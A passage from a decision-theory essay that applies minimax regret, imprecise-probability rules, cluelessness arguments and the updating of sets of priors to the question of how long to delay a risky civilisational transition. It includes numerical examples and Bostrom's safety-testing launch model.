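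With only A and B in the set, the maxmin planner waits 29.6 years, which gives a 70 percent chance of success under either hypothesis. That is further below the best attainable chance under B than under A, so the minimax-regret planner makes the transition almost five years sooner. Over the full ranges, the minimax-regret planner waits longer, because the maxmin planner considers only the worst combination of values and makes the transition after 20.3 years. Waiting 24.9 years instead lowers the guaranteed chance of success by only 0.2 percentage points and cuts the greatest regret by 2.5 points.

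The minimax-regret delay also depends on the optimistic ends of the ranges. If the planner learns that h is at least 0.009, the maxmin delay doesn't change, but the minimax-regret delay falls to about nine years, because the evidence has ruled out the low background risk that made a long wait so valuable.

### Hypotheses under which nothing helps

The maxmin rule gave no answer when certain failure (p0 = 1 and k = 0) was one of the hypotheses. Under that hypothesis the best attainable chance of success is zero, so every date has zero regret. Adding it to the example ranges therefore leaves the regret-minimising delay at 24.9 years.

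The nearly hopeless hypothesis (h = 0.01, k = 0.001, p0 = 1) pushed the maxmin delay to 95 years, but it has almost no influence on the minimax-regret delay, which again stays at 24.9 years. The best date under this hypothesis gives a 3.5 percent chance of success, so no choice can lose more than 3.5 percentage points. Lowering the smallest k in the ranges from 0.02 to 0.01 eliminated the maxmin delay but shortens the minimax-regret delay only to 24.5 years.

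The extremes of the set can still affect the choice when a lot could be gained or lost under a hypothesis. Raising the highest p0 from 0.5 to 0.75 lengthens the minimax-regret delay to 34.5 years, compared with 40.5 years under maxmin.

In *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, Puppe and Schlag (2006) question whether even the maxmin axioms require a planner to consider hopeless cases. The standard proof assumes that the possible payoffs in different states overlap. If every payoff in some states is lower than every payoff in the others, a planner can ignore those bad states and still satisfy the axioms. A state in which the transition is certain to fail meets this condition, because success is impossible there at any date and possible in every other state. The usual axioms for minimax regret have the same gap, so other rules can satisfy them too.

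Minimax regret handles a fate worse than extinction strangely. Suppose the planner is sure of the reference values but does not know whether survivors of the transition would reach a good future, worth 1, or a tyranny, worth −1. Never making the transition is best if the future would be a tyranny, but has a regret of 88.6 points if it would be good. The greatest regret is smallest if the planner waits 271 years, when the chance of reaching either future has fallen to half its maximum. The planner thus hedges by waiting until a background catastrophe has probably made the transition impossible, and it is hard to see why anyone would want that.

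### An option that nobody picks

Regret depends on the menu of available options, because the menu determines the best attainable result. An option can therefore affect the choice without being chosen.

Suppose the planner can go now or in 40 years, and that A and B are the only hypotheses.

| Option | Success if A | Success if B | Greatest regret, two options | Greatest regret, three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
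| Now | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.245 | 0.347 |
| 40 years | 0.745 | 0.640 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| 120 years | 0.847 | 0.298 | – | 0.602 |

When the only options are going now and waiting 40 years, going now has a regret of 0.245 if A is true and waiting has a regret of 0.260 if B is true, so the planner goes now. Adding a 120-year pause as a third option makes the planner switch to waiting 40 years, even though the pause would be a terrible choice under B and the planner does not pick it. The pause raises the best attainable result under A from 0.745 to 0.847, which pushes the regret of going now above 0.260.

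Halpern and Leung describe a similar reversal. A delivery robot that may have broken some cupcakes can carry on, go back or stop to check. Minimising the greatest regret favours checking, but it favours carrying on once the robot has a fourth option with twice the possible gain and loss of carrying on.

The reversal is a practical problem because people disagree about whether a very long pause is feasible. A 120-year pause might require governments to enforce a ban for several generations. Two planners who agree about h, k and p0, and who both reject such a pause, can still choose dates 40 years apart because one thinks it could be enforced and the other does not.

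When any date up to some limit is available, the effect is smoother. The next table again uses only A and B.

| Longest feasible delay (years) | Minimax-regret delay (years) | Maxmin delay (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16.6 | 29.6 |
| 60 | 21.0 | 29.6 |
| 80 | 23.5 | 29.6 |
| 117.6 or more | 24.9 | 29.6 |

A planner who would never wait more than 25 years must therefore find out whether civilisation could delay the transition for 80 years. Extending the limit beyond 117.6 years makes no difference, because a longer pause is not best under either hypothesis.

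The planner could treat feasibility as another unknown, so that an attempt at a 120-year pause might hold or might collapse after 40 years. The regret of going now is still 0.347 if A is true and the pause would have held, so the planner waits 40 years. The mere possibility that the pause is feasible has the same effect on the decision as certainty.

### Is it irrational to depend on the menu?

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. The underlying consistency condition is that an option the planner would reject from a small menu should not become the choice when more options are added. The planner violates this condition by rejecting the 40-year wait when the only alternative is to go now, but choosing it once the 120-year pause is also available.

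The violation makes the outcome depend on procedure. A committee that applies the rule to all three options waits 40 years. If it strikes out the 120-year pause before applying the rule, because no member wants it, it goes now. Whoever controls the agenda can choose between these results. The rule also gives people who favour haste a reason to argue that a long pause is impossible, and people who favour delay a reason to argue that it could work, even if neither group would vote for one.

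The same problem can arise for a single person over time. Hayashi proves that a person whose choices depend on the menu cannot be fully consistent from one stage of a decision to the next, because discarding an option at one stage can change the choice at a later one.

Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge*, replies that a decision-maker needs a reasonable choice from the options actually available, and that what they would choose from a different set of options is irrelevant. On this view, a planner with three options need not consider what they would have chosen from two. Manski also points out that Chernoff appealed only to intuition and never showed that minimax regret leads to worse results.

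Manski's argument is a good reply when the planner knows which options are available, as a doctor usually knows which treatments a hospital can offer. In the timing problem, people dispute which options are available, so the planner has to consider more than one possible set.

Axiomatic work offers another defence of minimax regret by showing what a planner gains from accepting menu dependence. Puppe and Schlag compare minimax regret with maxmin under a shared list of mild conditions. With overlapping payoffs, maxmin is the only rule meeting those conditions that also ignores irrelevant options and satisfies certainty-independence. If the condition on irrelevant options is weakened and the independence condition is strengthened, the only such rule is minimax regret. Under the weaker condition, adding an option can change the ranking of the others only if the new option is the sole best one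 in some state.

The stronger condition concerns risks that the planner cannot influence. Suppose there is an even chance that outside events will settle the outcome regardless of the date chosen, bringing certain success if A is true and certain failure if B is true. The regret of every date halves, so the minimax-regret planner still waits 24.9 years. For the maxmin planner, B is now the worst case at every date, and the delay falls from 29.6 years to zero. It seems odd to abandon a long preparation because of risks that the choice of date cannot affect. A planner facing such risks has a good reason to prefer the minimax-regret rule, provided that the feasible dates are not in doubt.

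Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses menu dependence to define ambiguity in terms of behaviour. Under regret-based rules, a person with a single prior never reverses a choice when someone adds an irrelevant option, so a reversal reveals that the person perceives ambiguity. This helps an observer interpret the planner's choices, but it doesn't show that the planner should make them.

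Some rules fall between expected value and minimax regret. Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, gives axioms for rules that combine aversion to regret with judgements about how likely each state is. In one version, the planner raises each regret to a power and minimises the weighted average. With equal weights on A and B, a power of 1 gives the expected-value delay of 14.9 years, a power of 2 gives 22.7 years, and very high powers approach 24.9. All versions except expected value still depend on the menu. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, proposed an iterated form of minimax regret. It has all eight properties that Nordbrock wanted from a rational criterion, but only in decision problems that meet certain conditions.

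### Letting chance choose the date

Randomising can reduce the greatest regret. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the benefit of randomising with a game in which a player wins by matching an opponent's choice of left or right. If the player always chooses the same side, the opponent can win by choosing the other. Tossing a coin guarantees the player an even chance of winning, as long as the opponent can't respond to how the coin lands.

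When the only options are to act now or wait 40 years, a lottery that gives the 40-year wait a 49 percent chance cuts the greatest regret from 0.245 to 0.126. If the 120-year pause is also available, the best lottery gives the 40-year wait a 69 percent chance and the pause none. With randomising, adding the pause therefore changes the odds instead of suddenly reversing the choice, even though the pause itself is never chosen. When every date is available, a lottery has no advantage for A and B, because a 24.9-year wait is a better compromise than any mixture of earlier and later dates.

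A lottery is easier to defend when there are many separate cases. Manski considers a health planner who can give different treatments to different patients. Suppose treatment A cures between 50 and 60 percent of patients and treatment B between 30 and 90 percent. The maxmin planner gives everyone A. The minimax-regret planner gives B to 57 percent of patients and A to the rest, so the cure rate is at most 17 percentage points below what the better treatment would have achieved, compared with 40 if everyone gets A and 30 if everyone gets B. The planner can carry out this compromise directly, because some patients receive each treatment whichever is better.

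One civilisation making one irreversible transition can't be divided like this. The lottery has a low regret only before the draw. If it selects "now" and A is true, the chance of success is 50 percent, just as if the planner had chosen that date deliberately. The planner also has no obvious reason to obey the draw, because the menu and the evidence are the same just after it as before, so the rule again recommends a lottery. Halpern and Leung, who do not require that every mixture be available, note that randomising may be difficult or infeasible for some decision-makers. A government would also have to explain to its citizens why it had left their survival to a random draw.

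### Points lost or share lost

So far regret has meant percentage points of success. A planner could instead measure it as a share of the best attainable result:

1 − S_i(T) / [max over t of S_i(t)]

This makes little difference for the example ranges, because the best attainable chances under A and B are similar. The delay rises from 24.9 to 25.8 years, and the greatest loss is 19 percent of what was attainable.

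Absolute and relative regret treat nearly hopeless hypotheses very differently. In the case where the best date gives only a 3.5 percent chance of success, going after 24.9 years gives 1.9 percent. The absolute regret is 1.6 percentage points, but the relative regret is 45 percent of the attainable chance. Adding this hypothesis to the example ranges leaves the absolute-regret delay unchanged but lengthens the relative-regret delay to 37.8 years. If failure is certain whatever the date, relative regret is zero divided by zero, and the planner must decide separately how to treat that case.

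Relative regret can be read as a special case of a rule that Halpern and Leung propose, in which the planner multiplies the regret under each hypothesis by a weight before finding the greatest. Dividing regret by the best attainable chance gives the nearly hopeless hypothesis about 26 times the weight of B. That extra weight is difficult to justify because it comes only from how little anyone could achieve under the hypothesis. Halpern and Leung's weights instead express how seriously the planner takes each hypothesis. If A and B are the only possibilities and B gets half the weight of A, the delay under absolute regret is 35.8 years. A planner who uses such weights has to defend them, much as a Bayesian has to defend a prior.

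The best argument for relative regret is that uncertainty about the value of success need not affect it. Suppose success is worth ten times as much if B is true as it is if A is true, and that the years before the transition don't count. Measured in units of value, every regret under B is then ten times as large, and the delay falls to 4.4 years. The value of success cancels out of relative regret, so the delay stays at 25.8 years. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether the planner thinks a more valuable future deserves more protection.

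Relative regret also depends on whether the planner counts successes or failures. For A and B, the delay is 25.8 years if the planner minimises the greatest share of attainable success that could be lost, but about 19 years if the planner minimises the greatest ratio of the chance of failure to the lowest attainable chance. Absolute regret gives 24.9 years either way, because raising the chance of success by one percentage point lowers the chance of failure by the same amount.

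## Imprecise beliefs and a range of permissible dates

Except in ties, every rule so far gives a single date, even though the ranges for h, k and p0 are wide. For the example ranges, maxmin gives 20.3 years and minimax regret gives 24.9. Some philosophers and statisticians think that evidence this weak cannot support such an exact answer. Their rules discard the options that the evidence counts against and permit the rest.

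### Credal sets

These rules represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single distribution. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley developed the two best-known versions. Levi thought that a person might decline to name a probability because of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not justify one, rather than out of confusion or laziness (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*).

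Walley explained the set of probabilities through the prices a person would accept for bets. Suppose someone believes only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 28 and 70 percent, and a ticket pays a dollar if the coin lands heads. They would pay up to 28 cents for the ticket and sell it for 70 cents or more. At prices in between, they have no reason to do either. A Bayesian has one price, and would buy below it and sell above it.

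Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule uses the same kind of set. For the timing problem, the credal set contains every probability distribution over the example ranges, including those that assign probability 1 to a single combination of h, k and p0.

### Three tests for discarding an option

An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the credal set. It is maximal if no other single option has a higher expected value under every distribution. Interval dominance is a weaker test that discards an option only if its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some other option.

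Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares the tests on six bets on the coin just described.

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | E-admissible | Maximal | Passes interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | No | No | No |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | No | Yes | Yes |
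| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | No | No | Yes |

Bet 1 is better than bet 6 at every chance of heads up to 75 percent, so bet 6 is not maximal. Interval dominance still permits bet 6, because it is worth 2.78 at best and no bet is sure to be worth more than 2.35. The test compares one bet's best case with another's worst case, even if the two cases assume different chances of heads for the same coin.

Bet 5 is never the best bet, but no single bet beats it at every chance of heads. A lottery that gives bet 2 a 20 percent chance and bet 3 an 80 percent chance does beat it, because the lottery pays 2.4 on average whichever way the coin lands. Troffaes suggests this is a reason to discard bet 5, and so to prefer E-admissibility to maximality.

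In general, as in the table, every E-admissible option is maximal and every maximal option passes interval dominance, once we have removed any option that is worse than another whatever happens. More definite beliefs leave fewer options under all three tests.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) tentatively prefers maximality, partly because it permits the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn problems, which E-admissibility and expected utility both forbid. So anyone who thinks those choices are reasonable has a reason to tolerate options like bet 5.

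### From today to 118 years

In the timing problem, E-admissibility and maximality permit the same delays. The best delay varies smoothly from zero to 117.6 years across the example ranges, so every delay in between is best under some combination of values. Under every combination, the chance of success falls steadily after the best date, so waiting longer than 117.6 years is always worse than waiting exactly that long.

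A planner may make the transition today, which is best under hypothesis B, or wait 117.6 years, which is best under hypothesis A. The only firm advice is therefore to wait no more than about 118 years.

Interval dominance permits any delay up to 608 years. It permits a 600-year wait, for example, because that wait could give 54.9 percent if h is 0.001, which is more than the best guarantee available, 54.4 percent. It is hard to see why a planner would want a rule this permissive. Troffaes considers interval dominance useful as a quick first screening before the more demanding tests.

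E-admissibility and maximality can differ when there are only a few options. Suppose that A and B are the only hypotheses and that the planner has three options: go today, wait 40 years, or wait 20 years under a badly run programme. The bad management lowers the chance of success by five percentage points, to 60 percent under A and 71 percent under B. The 20-year wait is still maximal, because going today is worse under A and waiting 40 years is worse under B. But it is not the best option for any probability of A, so it is not E-admissible. Tossing a coin between the other two options would be better under both hypotheses.

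Even the upper limit depends on ignoring the value of life before the transition. If those years count and success might be worth 1,000 years of present life or less, never making the transition is best when h is 0.001, so "never" is also permissible and there is no upper limit.

### What would narrow the interval

Better evidence about one parameter can move either end of the interval. In each row of the next table, the planner learns one thing and the other example ranges stay the same.

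| What the planner learns | Shortest permissible delay (years) | Longest permissible delay (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0 | 117.6 |
| h is at least 0.002 | 0 | 85.2 |
| h is at least 0.005 | 0 | 45.8 |
| h is at most 0.002 | 4.8 | 117.6 |
| p0 is at most 0.2 | 0 | 71.8 |
| p0 is at least 0.4 | 9.1 | 117.6 |
| k is at least 0.06 | 0 | 57.0 |

Raising the lowest plausible background hazard from 0.001 to 0.005 shortens the interval of permissible dates by more than 70 years but would not change the maxmin date. To rule out making the transition today, the planner would have to show that h is below about 0.0022, that p0 is above a third, or that k is above 0.09. Even the middle ranges used earlier to illustrate ranked sets leave every delay from 7.5 to 46 years permissible.

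The interval has exact ends, which depend on the exact ranges used to produce it. If k could be as low as 0.01 instead of 0.02, the longest permissible delay rises from 117.6 to 170.5 years. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, objects that imprecise beliefs face the same worry about arbitrariness that was meant to motivate them, and argues that we should instead be uncertain about what to believe. In the timing problem, that would mean assigning probabilities to different views about the ranges, which would bring back a single best date and the need to defend those probabilities.

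### Choosing a date inside the interval

A planner can have no preference between two dates without being indifferent between them. Suppose the planner has no preference between going today, with a 50 percent chance of success under A and 90 percent under B, and waiting 30 years, with about 70 percent under both. A new emergency plan then raises today's chance of success by one percentage point under each hypothesis. An indifferent planner would now prefer to go today. But going today, at 51 and 91 percent, is still worse than waiting under A and better under B, so this planner still has no preference. The plan would have to add more than 20 points under A to make going today better under both hypotheses.

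The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) treats this insensitivity to small improvements as the distinguishing feature of options that cannot be compared. Modest gains in safety or speed will therefore rarely settle the planner's choice between dates that are far apart, though they still matter when choosing between two plans with the same date.

The planner still has to pick one date, and one way is to apply a second rule to the permissible options. In Levi's theory, an option must first be E-admissible and may then have to meet further conditions that reflect the agent's values, such as security against bad outcomes. In Troffaes's coin example, bet 3 has the best worst case among the E-admissible bets, whereas the maxmin rule alone selects bet 5. In the timing problem, applying maxmin only to the permissible dates still gives 20.3 years, because that date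 is inside the permissible interval, as is the minimax-regret date.

A second rule for choosing among the permissible dates can also bring back the precision the planner wanted to avoid. The midpoint of the interval is 58.8 years, but the best delay at the midpoint of each parameter's range is 16.7 years. Both delays come from taking midpoints, and the evidence doesn't favour either.

Another way to choose a date is by vote. The encyclopedia entry describes the credal set as a committee whose members each have precise beliefs. Here the committee could have 27 advisers, one for each combination of the low, reference and high values of the three parameters. Each adviser's chance of success rises to a single peak and then falls as the date gets later, so the median of their favourite dates would beat any other date in a majority vote. That median is 18.5 years from now, or 16.3 years if the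 midpoints of the ranges replace the reference values. Without the nine advisers who believe h is 0.01, it is between 23 and 24 years.

The vote is fairly stable because the median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying views are. For the same reason, an adviser who expects a loss of 35 percentage points has no more influence than an adviser who expects a loss of 1 point. Choosing the advisers also amounts to choosing a prior, since inviting two people with the same view doubles that view's weight.

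The planner could instead decide by other values, such as cost, public consent or fairness between generations, which deserve more weight when the chance of success doesn't determine a date. Or the planner could pick a date arbitrarily, without claiming that it is better than the others. An arbitrary choice is harmless when the options are nearly equal, but here the true parameter values could make one permissible date far better than another.

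### Sequences of choices that lose for sure

The best-known objection to imprecise beliefs comes from *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010). It concerns someone who thinks, for example, that the probability of rain tomorrow lies anywhere between 10 and 80 percent. They know in advance that they will be offered two bets, one immediately after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

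The first bet is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60 percent, and the second if it is above 40 percent. Each bet is therefore optional for this person, who may refuse the first and then the second and so give up a certain $5. Anyone with a single probability would take at least one of the bets. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities, even when their evidence is poor.

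Choosing only when to go does not lead to a loss like this, because every stopping date up to 117.6 years is best under some hypothesis. The loss can occur when the planner has other decisions to make along the way. Suppose a government can pay for a research programme that adds two percentage points to the chance of success if the wait lasts at least a century and subtracts one if it is shorter. Paying is permissible, since it could be the first step of a very long wait, and going today is still permissible afterwards. But a government that does both has a 49 percent chance of success under A and 89 percent under B, when it could have had 50 and 90 percent by going today without paying.

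Elga considers three ways to block such losses. The first is to hold that refusing one bet narrows the person's beliefs, so that they will accept the other. Elga objects that refusing a bet gives them no evidence about the weather, so it should no more change their beliefs than putting on a rain poncho should make them more confident of rain.

The second is that someone who refuses the first bet should plan to accept the second bet and then follow that plan. The third is that refusing both bets is irrational as a sequence, even if each refusal is acceptable by itself. Elga objects to both proposals on the same grounds. A person who has refused the first bet and a person who was never offered it face exactly the same possible gains and losses from the second bet. If they care only about money, the same choices should be rational for each of them.

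Defenders have several replies. According to the encyclopedia entry, Elga was wrong to think that no rule for imprecise beliefs could forbid refusing both bets, and he has since acknowledged this. A maxmin agent who reasons backwards from the second bet will take the first, because they would then take the second to lock in the $5, whereas if they refused the first they would also refuse the second, since it might lose money. But this defends only a rule of always assuming the worst, which is little help to a planner who turned to credal sets to avoid doing that.

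In *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, Lennertz follows the philosopher Sarah Moss, who suggests that people with imprecise beliefs must identify with one precise probability when they choose. A planner who identified with the same values of h, k and p0 in every decision would avoid sure losses, but would have to choose those values.

A constraint on plans seems more promising. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) use the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's rule of wise choice. A plan is acceptable under this rule only if the agent never has a reason to abandon it partway through and no other such plan leads to a better result. Paying for the research programme and then going today fails, because going today without paying is better under every hypothesis. Refusing both of Elga's bets fails for the same reason. Paying and then waiting 117.6 years passes, and so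 does going today without paying.

This makes the past relevant, which Elga thinks it should not be. But wise choice never requires an agent to take an option they consider worse than another. It restricts them only when they have no preference, and then it seems reasonable to choose whichever option fits what they have already done. For example, a government that has paid for a century of research acts inconsistently only if it then decides to make the transition early.

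The encyclopedia entry adds that if the objection worked, the same argument would show that any two goods can be compared, even two very different careers, and that this conclusion is too strong. Even if imprecise beliefs cause trouble in sequences of choices, they might still be the right response to the evidence.

### Cluelessness

A second objection is that these rules permit so much that they give no guidance. Philosophers have discussed this mostly as a problem about the distant effects of ordinary actions. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves separates simple cases from complex ones. In a simple case, we have no more reason to expect the unforeseen effects to be good than bad, so we can treat the two as balanced. In a complex case, we have reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Choosing between March and April for the transition would slightly change who is born afterwards, which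 is a simple case, but choosing between this decade and the next century is a complex one.

Mogensen applies maximality to a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on each wish it grants a seriously ill child, while the Against Malaria Foundation can save a child's life for about $4,500. The direct benefits strongly favour the Against Malaria Foundation, but saving lives may also raise or lower population growth, which may help or harm civilisation in the long run. Even a tiny change in the risk of human extinction could outweigh the direct benefits. Mogensen thinks that some reasonable probability distribution favours Make-A-Wish, in which case maximality permits a donor to choose either charity. He is inclined to believe the usual view that the Against Malaria Foundation is better, but knows of no decision theory that supports it without understating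 how uncertain the long-run effects are.

In Kollin and colleagues' numerical version, saving the child is worth 10 and granting the wish is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. Granting the wish leaves the chance of running out at 30 percent, so its expected value is 6. If saving the child could leave that chance anywhere between 30 and 80 percent, its expected value lies anywhere between 15 and −60. This 75-point range is much larger than the obvious 9-point difference between saving the child and granting the wish.

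DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, goes further and argues that we are never justified in preferring one action to another because of its total consequences. Such a preference requires a reason to think that an ideal reasoner, able to add up all the consequences, would share it. In DiGiovanni's view we have no such reason for any pair of actions, because we are unaware of many possible consequences and understand the others only coarsely. DiGiovanni rejects the common reply that the unknown effects cancel out on average, arguing that discovering one new effect should change what we expect of the others, so that we could no longer expect them to cancel.

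If DiGiovanni is right, the small model's 118-year limit is too confident. The model can exclude longer waits only because it lists every way waiting could help. The argument is disputed, and in *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (June 2026) invited critical essays, with a prize of up to $50,000 for an exceptional one. *subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a forum post that links to Elga's paper, dismisses the worry by arguing that beliefs should be precise. That reply is only as strong as Elga's case against constraints on plans.

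Others accept that many options cannot be compared but deny that this is a fault. According to the encyclopedia entry, imprecise probabilities were designed partly to represent the inability to rank some options. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield observe that incomplete preferences are common in everyday life and argue that decision theory should advise people who have them. DiGiovanni also stresses that the argument applies only to impartial concern for all consequences, so honesty, compassion and other values can still guide a choice.

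Kollin and colleagues propose a more definite solution, called bracketing. Roughly, the decision-maker sets aside the people for whom they cannot tell which option is better and decides by the interests of everyone else. This could greatly narrow the range of permissible dates. If the planner cannot tell which dates are better for future generations, for example, they count only people now alive. With Bostrom's mortality rates and the example ranges for p0 and k, waiting longer than 9.6 years is then impermissible, because ageing would kill too many of those people during the wait.

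It seems odd for ignorance about the future to lead to such haste. The planner would ignore almost everyone the transition affects because their interests are hard to judge. Bracketing can also rank options in a circle, so that each is worse than the next, although Kollin and colleagues show that combining it with wise choice prevents sure losses.

### Does indeterminacy favour the default?

When no date is clearly better than the others, decision-makers may be inclined to keep the existing timetable. Bewley formalizes this idea in *Knightian Decision Theory*. He drops the axiom that a person can compare any two options and adds an assumption of inertia: there is a status quo, and a person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it. With imprecise beliefs, they prefer the alternative exactly when it is better than the status quo under every distribution in the credal set.

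Applied to the example ranges, this rule mostly repeats whatever default the planner starts with.

| Default | Delay under inertia (years) | Success if A | Success if B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go today | 0 | 50% | 90% |
| Go in 20 years | 20 | 65% | 76% |
| Keep waiting until going is clearly better | 117.6 | 85% | 31% |

If the default is to go today, the planner goes today, because no alternative is better under every combination of values. If the default is to keep waiting, the planner goes only once further waiting would do harm under every combination, which happens after 117.6 years. The rule does reject some extreme defaults. For example, if a treaty fixed the transition for 200 years from now, any delay between about 66 and 118 years would be better under every combination.

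The result therefore depends on what counts as the status quo, and people can reasonably disagree about that. If companies are already building the technology, the status quo is an early transition, and a government has to act to delay it. If the law forbids the final step, the status quo is to wait. A company and a regulator could have the same credal set and both follow Bewley's rule, but if they assume different status quos, each will conclude that the other has the burden of proof.

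Inferring from indeterminacy that we should keep the default also requires a separate premise. The default is not clearly better than the other permissible dates, even if none of them is clearly better than it. Bewley assumes inertia separately because dropping completeness does not imply it.

Inertia prevents losses in some sequences of choices but causes them in others. A government whose status quo is to go today will not pay for the century-long research programme, because paying and waiting is not clearly better, so it avoids that loss. But someone who starts with no bets and judges Elga's two offers one at a time has to refuse both. The other rules permit this loss, while inertia requires it unless the person considers the two bets together.

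There can be independent reasons to keep a timetable, such as the expense of changing it or other countries' plans that rely on it. Wang and Gilboa (2019), in *Rational status quo*, also identify conditions under which keeping the status quo is compatible with a fully rational model. The decision-maker in their model holds several theories, one of which is that the current choice is best, and keeps that choice as long as this theory performs better than the others on past cases. That could justify a doctor who keeps prescribing a familiar drug, but a transition that nobody has ever made has no past cases to support the default timetable.

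## Updating on evidence and keeping to a plan

So far the planner has chosen a date once and kept to it. A real civilisation can decide each year whether to go or wait, knowing a little more each time. A planner with a single prior handles this easily, but one with a set of priors needs a way to revise the whole set. If they apply the same rule again each year, they can go at a date the rule would never have recommended at the start.

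### Launching when the tests allow it

Bostrom's model of safety testing applies a single prior to repeated decisions. At the start, developers have a system they could launch but don't know how dangerous it is. The chance that launching it ends in catastrophe is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and the developers think all seven are equally likely. Safety work lowers the risk, very quickly at first and more slowly once researchers have solved the easier problems.

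Each time this work has cut the risk by another 20 percent, the developers run a test. If the current risk is r, the system fails with probability r and passes with probability 1 − r. The developers then apply Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of each level by the chance of the observed result at that level, and rescale the seven numbers to add up to one.

A single test result can change the estimated risk substantially. The average risk is 50 percent at the start and 40 percent by the first test. A pass lowers it to 24 percent, and a fail raises it to 64 percent. But a system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time, so a few tests can't reliably distinguish the two, though they are better at identifying systems with a very high risk.

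The solution is a policy that specifies whether to launch or keep working at every moment and for every state of belief. Bostrom computes it by reasoning backwards from the end in steps of 0.05 years. In most scenarios the expected delay is short but not zero. Unless the system starts out very risky, the launch typically comes within a year or two. Testing always raises expected utility compared with the best fixed pause under the same prior, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. The gains look small, partly because the model assumes infrequent and insensitive tests. They also depend on decision-makers letting the results change the launch date.

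This prior is as hard to defend as one over h, k and p0, and a planner who rejects it might use a set of priors instead.

### Revising a set of priors

*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) points out that there is one standard way to revise a single prior but no agreed way to revise a set of priors. The most common method applies Bayes' rule to each prior separately and keeps all the results.

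Suppose the planner in the testing model requires only that each of the seven levels has a probability of at least 5 percent. Just before the first test, the average risk could be from 15 to 65 percent, depending on the prior. The range becomes 6 to 46 percent after a pass and 44 to 76 percent after a fail. This seems sensible, since a pass lowers the whole range and a fail raises the bottom of it a long way.

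The method fails if the set includes a prior that assigns probability one to something. For example, a prior that gives the 99 percent level a probability of one will still do so after a hundred passed tests. With such a prior in the set, a maxmin planner can learn nothing from the tests, and only the safety work can bring the launch closer. The sets in earlier sections that contained every distribution over the example ranges have this problem.

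In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1991) proposed maximum-likelihood updating for sets of priors. The planner keeps only the priors that gave the observed result the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. In the testing example, the average risk is then 6 percent after a pass and 76 percent after a fail, which is a lot to conclude from one test.

It does worse in the timing problem. Suppose the set contains only hypotheses A and B. A has the safer background, so surviving a single day is very slightly more likely under A. The planner therefore drops B the next morning and decides to wait 117.6 years. The same happens with the full example ranges, because only the combinations with the lowest background hazard remain, and A is the worst of those.

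### Evidence that makes beliefs vaguer

Updating each prior separately can also cause what statisticians call dilation, in which a precise belief becomes vague whatever the evidence turns out to be.

Suppose a planner knows that a transition has exactly an 80 percent chance of being safe. A free test gives the right answer with an unknown probability between 40 and 90 percent, whether or not the transition is safe.

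| Accuracy of the test | Chance of safety after a pass | Chance of safety after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 73% | 86% |
| 90% | 97% | 31% |

Before the test, the planner puts the chance of safety at 80 percent. Afterwards, depending on the result, the chance lies between 73 and 97 percent or between 31 and 86 percent. Either result replaces a single probability with a range that includes it, so the planner is less certain about the odds than before. This happens because the meaning of the result depends on how accurate the test is, which the planner doesn't know.

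Suppose the planner also has a fallback, such as a slower design known to have a 75 percent chance of being safe. Without the test, the planner chooses the transition, because its chance of success is 80 percent. With the test, a maxmin planner considers the lowest probability in the range, which is 73 percent after a pass and 31 percent after a fail, and chooses the fallback in both cases. Running the test therefore leads to a 75 percent chance of success, while ignoring it would have given 80 percent whatever the test's accuracy. A planner who foresees this will refuse the test even though it is free.

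A Bayesian never has a reason to refuse free information, because at worst it leaves the decision unchanged. Siniscalchi defends such refusals as a way for people to protect a plan from their own later choices. That describes this planner well, but it also implies that those later choices are bad by the planner's present standards.

Epstein and Schneider give a similar example with Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 others, which here are green or blue. Between 15 and 45 are blue. As before, a cautious person prefers a bet on "blue or green" to a bet on "red or green". Someone then draws a ball and announces whether it is green. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of red is at least 40 percent and the chance of blue could be as low as 33 percent, so the person now prefers "red or green". After either announcement, the person has no reason to keep the bet they first preferred.

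Such a person lacks dynamic consistency, which means that a plan made today is still preferred when its later steps come due.

### A plan that postpones itself

The maxmin planner in the timing problem has the same trouble, even without a test or announcement. With only A and B in the set, the plan is to make the transition after 29.6 years. If civilisation survives that long, the planner can apply the rule again, using the transition risks that remain. The table shows what happens if they do this each time the planned date arrives. The chances of success are for the worst case, given survival until then.

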